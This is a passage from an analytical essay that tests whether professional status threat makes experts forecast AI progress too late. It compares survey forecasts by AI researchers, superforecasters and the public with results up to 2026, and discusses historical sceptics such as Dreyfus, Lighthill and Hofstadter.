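This looks like Alexander's explanation on a larger scale, because people give later dates when they have difficult details in mind. Self-regard could also contribute, since one of the four jobs was the respondent's own. A survey could easily separate the two by replacing "AI researcher" with "historian" for a random half of respondents. If both halves gave equally late dates for full automation, reminding researchers of their own job would not explain the later dates.

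Thinking about particular jobs didn't make the answers consistent, either. In 2016 the people who went through this sequence gave a median of 100 years for a job that would be "among the final" ones to be automated, but 90 years for all jobs. Many respondents probably had no settled view and made up each answer on the spot. The previous question can influence a forecast like this as easily as a wish can.

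Because of the gap, people who cite the survey can also choose which date to quote. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation, six gave only the HLMI date and one also gave the much later date for full automation. HLMI may simply be the more familiar idea, but these counts are a reason not to suspect only sceptics of picking convenient evidence.

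### Researchers who studied in Asia and North America

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while those who had studied in North America gave 74. The medians for China and the United States alone were 28 and 76 years. The difference remained when Grace and colleagues controlled for citations, seniority, gender and question version. It was smaller in 2023, when respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents.

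All these researchers publish at the same conferences and win respect for the same skills. Professional status threat could explain the gap only if researchers educated in North America felt it much more strongly, and nobody has measured whether they do. If they did, they should also predict unusually late dates for their own job compared with other jobs. But the researchers who studied in Asia, who expected HLMI soonest, were if anything the most protective of their own job. They gave AI research about 3.5 times as many years as surgery, compared with 3 times for North America and 1.7 times for Europe.

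Where someone studied may be a proxy for many other things, including public attitudes to technology, how people interpret the question, and which researchers choose to move abroad. It is also a poor guide to where they work now. Still, a gap of 44 years between people in the same profession shows that much of the variation in forecasts must come from something other than professional pride, unless that pride varies enormously by country.

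### Experts and lay readers

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, compared experts with outsiders in early 2017. He surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. He asked them which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades, and when a computer would match or beat the typical person at most professions.

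The experts were more cautious than the readers on both questions. On average, AI experts thought that 31.1 of the occupations were at risk and robotics experts 29.0, compared with 36.5 for the readers. The median date for a 50% chance of a computer that could do most professions was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. This is the pattern one would expect if status threat were making the experts too cautious, since the readers had no professional standing in AI to lose.

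The results for single occupations are more suggestive. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the largest differences between experts and readers. Only 6% of experts thought electrical engineers were at risk, compared with 33% of readers, and for civil engineers the figures were 6% and 30%. Many AI and robotics experts trained as engineers or work with them, so they could be defending their own kind of work, but they might also know much more about what engineers do.

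But the experts also differed from the readers about economists (12% and 39%) and technical writers (31% and 54%). These gaps are about as large as the ones for engineers, and few AI experts have a reputation in either field, so pride in their own profession doesn't explain them. Pride in intellectual work generally might, or the experts may have better understood what the AI of 2017 could do with a difficult document.

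The readers were not a neutral comparison group. They had just read an article about a computer beating some of the world's best poker players, which also discussed a well-known study of jobs at risk from automation. For that study, economists and machine learning researchers had labelled 37 of the same 70 occupations as at risk, and the readers' median answer was also 37. The article may have influenced them, or people who open such an article may already expect a lot from machines. Some of the readers may also have been engineers or economists themselves, since 85% had a degree.

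Some researchers said that the public overestimates AI even when they weren't asked for a date. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents to name the most important misunderstandings behind other people's concerns about AI. Of the 74 who did, 13 said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is, and two said that people overestimate it. Correcting the public is flattering, which may have influenced these answers, but newspapers did publish many inaccurate claims about AI in 2016.

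Walsh was suspicious of enthusiasts. In an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, where researchers are trying to build machines with general abilities. About 64% of the people at that conference completed the survey, compared with 31% of everyone invited, and they typically gave earlier dates for the arrival of such machines than other respondents did. Their careers depended on that arrival, which may have made them hopeful, or they may have chosen the career because they already expected success.

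### Academics and laboratory staff

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. The interviews include the researchers' own reasons for their views, which the surveys mostly lack. Nine interviewees were academics, seven worked at frontier laboratories and four had left such laboratories. The laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained.

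The interviewees offered several explanations. One professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another academic said anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory researcher said managers there encouraged such discussions, while academics worried about losing funding. Others thought that laboratory staff had seen the speed of progress for themselves, or that the strongest believers leave universities to join the laboratories. The more sceptical participants pointed out that laboratories depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate.

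Fear of looking like a crackpot is a concern about status, but the threat comes from colleagues rather than machines. It could lead academics to give later dates in public even if they would be delighted to see machines do their research. It might also affect an anonymous survey less than a conference talk, whereas someone who has concluded that the date is late should give the same answer in both. The same pressure could lead laboratory staff to forecast earlier dates, because a person whose colleagues all expect automated research soon may find it embarrassing to doubt it.

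The participants' views don't divide neatly between proud academics and realistic laboratory staff. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Another, discussing what happens to researchers when AI starts to improve itself, said "You become irrelevant", and he expected companies to remove humans from the process by any means. He clearly saw the threat but still believed AI could do the work. In 15 of the interviews, participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. That belief might comfort an academic, but optimists held it as well as sceptics.

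Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined, and found ten of the participants through recommendations and personal contacts. Field alone developed the themes, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions into categories. The academics' greater doubt about explosive growth also doesn't imply a late forecast, since an academic could expect machines to do AI research by 2030 and still think shortages of computing power would keep progress steady.

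Following researchers as they change employers would be a better way to find out why the groups differ. If they become more optimistic only after joining a laboratory, the cause could be what they see there or what they stand to gain, but not optimism they already had. If their optimism fades after they leave, inside information is a less likely explanation, because they would still remember what they had seen. The four former laboratory researchers in these interviews held mixed views about the path to automated research, but Field and colleagues did not record what the four had thought before leaving.

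## How the forecasts turned out

Testing AI researchers' forecasts for bias requires comparing them with what machines later did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but by December 2026 enough had resolved to test for bias in two ways.

If status threat leads experts to predict AI advances too late, they should underestimate AI most in their own field, where they would lose the most status to a capable machine. A translator, for example, should underestimate AI more at translation than at surgery. Experts should also underestimate AI in their field more than people with no status there do.

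Some comparisons can only show that forecasters expected progress to be too slow. A 2023 forecast that a milestone would arrive in 2050 is already wrong if the milestone arrived in 2026. But if it is really a century away, nobody will know that the forecast was too early until 2050. Forecasts of a number on a fixed date, such as the best score on a test at the end of 2025, allow a fairer comparison because they can turn out too high or too low.

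### Experts and people with nothing at stake

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, but usually no special knowledge of AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Four of the 38 were about AI. Three of these asked how language models would score on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

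| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters, who had no reputation in AI research to protect, expected less of it than the experts on every question. If status threat were the main cause, we would expect the experts to have underestimated progress more.

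The same general progress in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so counting these as four separate errors would be a mistake. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied about a 0.2% chance of all four (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086). If the outcomes were as closely connected as possible, the chance could have been as high as 8.6%, and well-calibrated forecasters do sometimes see events that unlikely. The equivalent range for the superforecasters is 0.003% to 2.3%, which is harder to attribute to bad luck.

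The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on short-run questions, so general forecasting skill doesn't explain why the experts did better on AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more than the superforecasters from both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. This looks more like optimism about their own fields than a response to feeling threatened by them.

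The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. That was only five problems out of 15, so a little luck could have made a large difference. On most questions, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. Where they differed, the experts tended to predict more progress.

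By spring 2026 this difference had reversed on some questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists forecast when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does most non-physical professional work better than 90% of the people in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

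Panellists gave these AGI dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, so their forecasts without that assumption are later. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does arrive by then, experts gave a 50% chance that it will be by 2050 and a 75% chance that it will be by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the date with an even chance falls between the two. Panellists were also forecasting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expected such a machine in 2040 could therefore have answered 2050 if they thought the other panellists would dispute it for ten years.

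Status threat would predict the experts' later dates for AGI and long software tasks, though the gaps are only two or three years and the "experts" include economists and policy researchers. The public gave a much later date for software tasks, which status threat would not predict, because most people have no status as programmers to protect.

Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. In summer 2025, panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. When the same people answered again nine months later, the average had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89), by 0.20 among experts (from 7.86 to 8.06) and by 0.07 among the public (from 7.18 to 7.25). The experts' smaller change fits the prediction that threatened experts are slow to change their minds, but they also started with the highest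 estimate and so had less need to raise it. The starting estimates don't explain the public's result, since the public started lowest and moved least.

Even the updated forecasts soon looked likely to be too low. All three groups expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would be ones that take a person three to four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

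The widest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts. Its author, the writer Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that developments company leaders expected within six months took six to 18. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters did, however, correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

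Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the result supports his general outlook. But he also judged his own forecasts harshly. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult math problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He says he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

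Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same authors, puts the real pace at about 70–90% of the scenario's. Even so, *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

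The strong claim that status threat explains most expert scepticism fits this record poorly, since people with no standing in AI were usually at least as sceptical as the experts. Threat may still have a smaller effect, which experts' greater knowledge could hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge of the field makes experts' forecast dates ten years earlier than other people's, and that threat makes them three years later. The experts' dates would still be seven years earlier, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the three-year delay.

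### Own field and other fields

Comparing the same people's forecasts for different subjects avoids some of this difficulty. Epoch AI scored a survey, taken around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of them had five years or less.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
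|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Of the five benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified are the closest to AI professionals' daily work. The median forecast was almost exactly right for the first and too high for the second. The clear underestimate was in cybersecurity, which was probably not the speciality of most forecasters. Epoch AI read the reasons some of them gave and found two likely sources of that error. The forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend in scores, and they expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make a model look dangerous.

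There was hardly any bias to explain in this group's benchmark forecasts. But the group was unusual, because its members were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance, so enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy. Outside the benchmarks, the group erred in both directions. It forecast combined revenue of $16 billion for three AI companies, which turned out to be $30.4 billion, and it forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

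A smaller set of forecasts suggests that accuracy depends more on the kind of task than on whose task it is. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. By mid-August, progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem and produced new results that would merit publication, though perhaps without being able to write them up well enough. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted.

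The author also points out that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The same is true of most scored forecasts, because scoring requires a definite result and machines have improved fastest at work where someone can check the result. Records like these probably exaggerate how far people have underestimated AI at less tidy work, including much of what researchers do.

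Most forecasts about people's own jobs cannot be checked yet. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults and Anthropic staff, includes some that can be checked in 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs, although 39% of adults expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by the same date. These workers may be making an exception for themselves. Their answers could also be sensible, because a roofer or a nurse may think that a machine will find a new drug long before it can climb a ladder or turn a patient over.

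More than half of Anthropic staff expected this of their own jobs. They have valuable skills to lose, but they also gain if their employer's products succeed, and those who expect to hand over their current work may be looking forward to a better job. Status threat can't be the reason if these forecasts turn out to be too early.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest known error in the surveys of AI researchers is about mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when AI would be able to do various research tasks. The combined forecasts for a 50% chance were 12 years for replicating a high-quality machine learning paper, 19 years for researching and writing one, 22 years (2045) for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years (2050) for solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems.

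Both came in 2026. Planned Obsolescence reports that by August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Because a human was involved in that proof, it matches the survey question less closely than the September result does.

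The researchers' dates were therefore about 19 years too late for publishable theorems and 24 years too late for long-standing problems. They had not corrected this error a year later. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a long-standing problem was about 2054.

Most AI researchers have no reputation for proving theorems, so they had little professional standing to defend when forecasting progress on long-standing problems. Their forecast for a task closer to their own work, researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, was earlier, at 2042. If machines could already do this in 2024, the forecast was off by 18 years, and if they manage it only in 2028, it will be off by 14. The error can't turn out to be as large as the one for long-standing problems, so among these research tasks, the researchers' forecast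 was least accurate where they had the least standing to defend.

That comparison leaves out the forecast most likely to reflect pride, the date when the whole job of AI researcher will be automated. The researchers put that date later than HLMI, and it has not yet arrived. If machines take over the job by 2030, the error in that forecast will be larger than any of the errors about mathematics.

Mathematics isn't entirely neutral for AI researchers either, because many of them studied it and people who value cleverness often see mathematics as its purest form. The intellectuals Turing described might have been reluctant to imagine a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis even if they could not have proved a theorem themselves. A better test would compare forecasts that mathematicians and AI researchers made on the same day, but no one seems to have collected such forecasts from mathematicians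 in 2023.

People who weren't especially sceptical about AI were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This was much earlier than the surveyed researchers' date, but it also covered AI that only helped. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people believed that, and they could do so without feeling that AI threatened their status.

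### Forecasters predicting their own replacement

AI is getting better at forecasting, the skill superforecasters are known for. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the accuracy of AI systems with a standard that superforecasters set in 2024. In early 2026 the institute asked its panel when AI would beat that standard. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

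The superforecasters gave the earliest date, and the people whose status was not at risk gave the latest. If status threat made people predict dates that are too late, we would expect the opposite.

The institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the panellists who gave early dates also thought that beating the standard would prove little. The superforecasters had set the standard on different questions from those AI systems now answer, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgment does. The institute also keeps testing new systems, so one may eventually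 pass by luck. If 30 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, there would be a 79% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.95³⁰).

A threatened expert who can't deny that a machine will pass a test can still dismiss the test as unimportant, so these objections are what one would expect from someone protecting their standing. They are also good objections, and a statistician with no stake in the matter could have made all of them. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to make them, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic of lucky passes. Good Judgment also reported that superforecasters were then still well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI (lower is better).

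Some of that lead soon disappeared. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the institute announced that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville, a forecaster himself, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true at the time, but he now considers AI close to human performance. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest, opposite to Good Judgment's.

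The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported in September that their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points in the spring contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that it was 0.26 points in the summer contest. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

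The median superforecaster's date of 2028 for AI to beat superforecasters could still be right, since matching them isn't enough, but it may be slightly late. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The experts' date of 2030 and the public's date of 2033 look less accurate.

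The superforecasters might have given an early date only because they follow AI closely or expect faster progress in general. Their forecasts on another subject offer a partial check. For eight-hour software tasks, where they have no special standing, they gave a date two years earlier than the experts did, and the gap was the same for their own replacement. They therefore made no visible exception for themselves relative to the experts. Their dates were nine years earlier than the public's for software but only five years earlier for forecasting, which could be a slight sign of reluctance. The difference could just as easily reflect how little most people know about software tests, or the two months between the surveys.

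Superforecasters may also be the wrong people to test for this bias. They earned their reputation by changing their minds when the evidence changed, so refusing to believe in a capable machine would damage their standing. A surgeon or a mathematician can be completely wrong about AI and still keep a professional reputation.

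## Experts who dismissed machines in the past

Some experts made confident statements about the limits of machines long enough ago that we can now check whether they were right. They usually gave their reasons, so we can also ask what they stood to lose if the machines succeeded.

In June 1949 the British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said we could not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. In *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography*, Garrison, Morton and Norman credit the lecture with prompting Turing's 1950 paper. Turing replied that, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine.

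A thinking computer might have made brains seem less special without making Jefferson a worse surgeon. His statement also wasn't a forecast that later events could refute. Language models now write sonnets, but Jefferson could have accepted this without changing his mind, because his condition was about what the machine feels.

### Critics of early AI research

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made claims that are easier to check. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Dreyfus's brother worked, hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists whose early success in distilling quicksilver convinced them that they could also make gold.

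Dreyfus thought that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack. People are aware of things at the edge of their attention, can tell what is essential from what isn't, and can leave things ambiguous until they need to be precise. He used chess to explain the third. A programmer has to define when a piece is in danger. That depends on whether another piece defends it, who is ahead, and whether a checkmate is coming, but some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the definition only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus argued that a program must either use a crude definition and play badly, or get stuck in a circular definition and never move.

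He expected computers to do well at simple formal tasks such as tic-tac-toe and checkers, but to make little progress at chess or Go. He thought everyday uses of language, including translation, were "totally intractable" for digital computers and would require a completely different kind of machine.

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Newell and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. But in 1967 Dreyfus lost to a chess program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue got around the problem of defining danger mainly by looking many moves ahead. Digital computers now also translate fluently. Dreyfus had a point about method, though, because programmers didn't achieve this fluency by writing down rules.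 He had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a neural network.

No program threatened to do philosophy better than Dreyfus, but he and his opponents both had theories to defend. A computer that understood language by following explicit rules would have been evidence against Dreyfus's view of the mind. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of "generating curious arguments", the best of which was supposedly that a computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

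The applied mathematician James Lighthill had even less at stake. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes him as "a famous hydrodynamicist", and nobody was building a machine to replace him in that field. Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's opinion of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

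Lighthill was doubtful mainly because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider 10 billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. A computer a hundred times faster can look only two steps further. He concluded that programs worked only when people had given them a lot of detailed knowledge about a narrow problem.

Lighthill wrote that the recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He was right to doubt broader predictions about machine intelligence. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and one exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing such predictions with the field's past record, and neither machine was built by the predicted date.

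He also readily accepted that machines could outperform skilled people. He praised an automatic aircraft landing system that performed better than human pilots. Regulators were satisfied that it would fail less than once in 10 million landings.

The only motives Lighthill speculated about were those of the people building robots. He offered the "highly uncertain hypothesis" that male scientists might build them to compensate for being unable to give birth, and cited as evidence that the robots played games and stacked toy bricks. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would have no bearing on whether the robots would ever work. His technical criticisms had more influence, and British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

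### Chess and Go players

Chess and Go players had much more to lose, because machines were competing with them at the skill that made them famous. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the strongest program of the time. The program Deep Thought beat him in 1989.

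Levy won his bet, which shows that a threatened expert can be right. He may still have been biased, because he would have won even if he had privately expected to stay ahead of machines for fifty years.

After Deep Blue, people who wanted a harder test for machines often suggested Go. A typical Go position has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good rule for judging who was winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years.

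In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, agreed to play it in March 2016. He predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. When he retired in 2019, he said that AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat.

Lee's prediction is the kind of error we would expect if status threat biases forecasts. But he had judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan, and it improved greatly in the five months before he played it. He had also said he was confident of winning "at least this time", so he wasn't denying that machines would eventually overtake him. Champions often expect to beat human opponents too. To find out whether facing a machine affected his forecast, we would have to compare it with the ones he made before matches against people who seemed about as strong.

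McDermott, an AI researcher with no chess title to defend, made a similar mistake. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admits that after Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996, he told his AI students it would be "many years before computers could challenge the best humans". The improved version won the next year. McDermott and Lee had both seen how well a machine played in one match and underestimated how much it would improve before the next. Coulom also predicted too late a date for Go, although a strong Go program would have raised his standing.

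### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has said publicly that machines threaten something he cares about. He has also made predictions about machines since the 1970s, so we can compare those predictions with his sense of threat.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought that only a program with general intelligence could play so well, and that such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that he got this idea from his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Hearst argued that the best players recognise kinds of position and that programs without this ability would never match them. At the time, the best programs played like good amateurs.

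In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quoted Hofstadter: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared the program to an aircraft that flies without flapping its wings. He now ranked music and literature above chess because they express emotions such as joy and resignation. He would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer created either at an artistic level.

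Hofstadter had predicted that a program as good at chess as Deep Blue would also have general intelligence. Deep Blue plainly didn't, so he had to give up the idea that chess required it, whatever he felt about machines, although this could look like lowering the value of a test because a machine had passed it. In a later essay, he wrote that he didn't feel "particularly threatened or upset" about chess.

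Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that programs would not compose beautiful music soon, because they would first need emotions as complex as ours. In the 1990s he came across EMI, a program that wrote pieces in the style of famous composers, and played one of its Chopin imitations on his piano. It sounded enough like Chopin to leave him "deeply troubled". He later had a pianist play a real Chopin mazurka and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the music faculty thought EMI's was the real one.

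In 2014 Hofstadter told a meeting of Google engineers that he was "terrified" of AI. Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis with him, was there and interviewed him afterwards. He said he hated EMI and was "extremely threatened by it", because it might destroy what he "most cherished about humanity". If a small chip could do what Chopin and Bach did, their minds would be much simpler than he had believed.

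Hofstadter felt threatened, but this wasn't quite professional status threat. He composes piano pieces himself, but he told Mitchell that he feared for humanity's greatest minds, not his own reputation. He also said that he didn't want machines to overtake people soon, because he didn't want them to leave his children "in the dust". That wish could bias a forecast as easily as professional pride could.

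#### Translation

Douglas Hofstadter's objections to machine translation concern a skill he is proud of. He has studied seven foreign languages and spent a year translating Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he granted that Google Translate was useful and covered far more languages than he did, but argued that it lacked "understanding". According to the blog post *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), his complaint was that the program translated from French, German and Chinese worse than he did.

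That was a fair comparison if the question was whether the program matched a very good translator. But Hofstadter was judging the program as it was in 2018 and didn't give a date for a better one, so we can't score the essay as a forecast.

By July 2023 he had changed his argument. In *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, published in The Atlantic, he accepted that someone who has never studied Chinese can now use software to write it fluently, though often with serious mistakes. He objected instead that people would stop learning languages. He compared using the software to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, and described his pride when French people took him for a native speaker. He clearly thought that something he valued was at risk, but he didn't deny what the software could do.

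#### His change of mind

*Doug Hofstadter* is Kim's 2023 interview with Hofstadter about recent AI. He said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. He now thought they might soon eclipse people, perhaps in five years or 20, though he had no real way of knowing. Their speed and knowledge made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior".

He also said he had expected slow progress because he learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he thought it would take an enormous amount of time to make such rigid machines behave fluidly. He said human-level AI was "so far away, I wasn't worried about it". By his account, he felt safe because he believed the machines were distant, whereas the claim that status threat biases forecasts requires that people believe this because it makes them feel safe.

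The order of events mostly supports his account. He saw no "danger on the horizon" when he made his pessimistic forecasts in the 1970s, and chess programs and EMI began to trouble him in the 1990s. If feeling threatened had led him to forecast later dates, we might see some sign of it from then on.

One rough sign points the other way. When Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked whether an explosion of machine intelligence was coming, Hofstadter answered that it was "very possible" and that he was "very frightened". He recalled writing an essay in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether our evolutionary successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it to 2033. These years aren't forecasts, but they went from 500 years ahead to about 100 and then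 to eight. The first drop came in the decade when he began to feel threatened.

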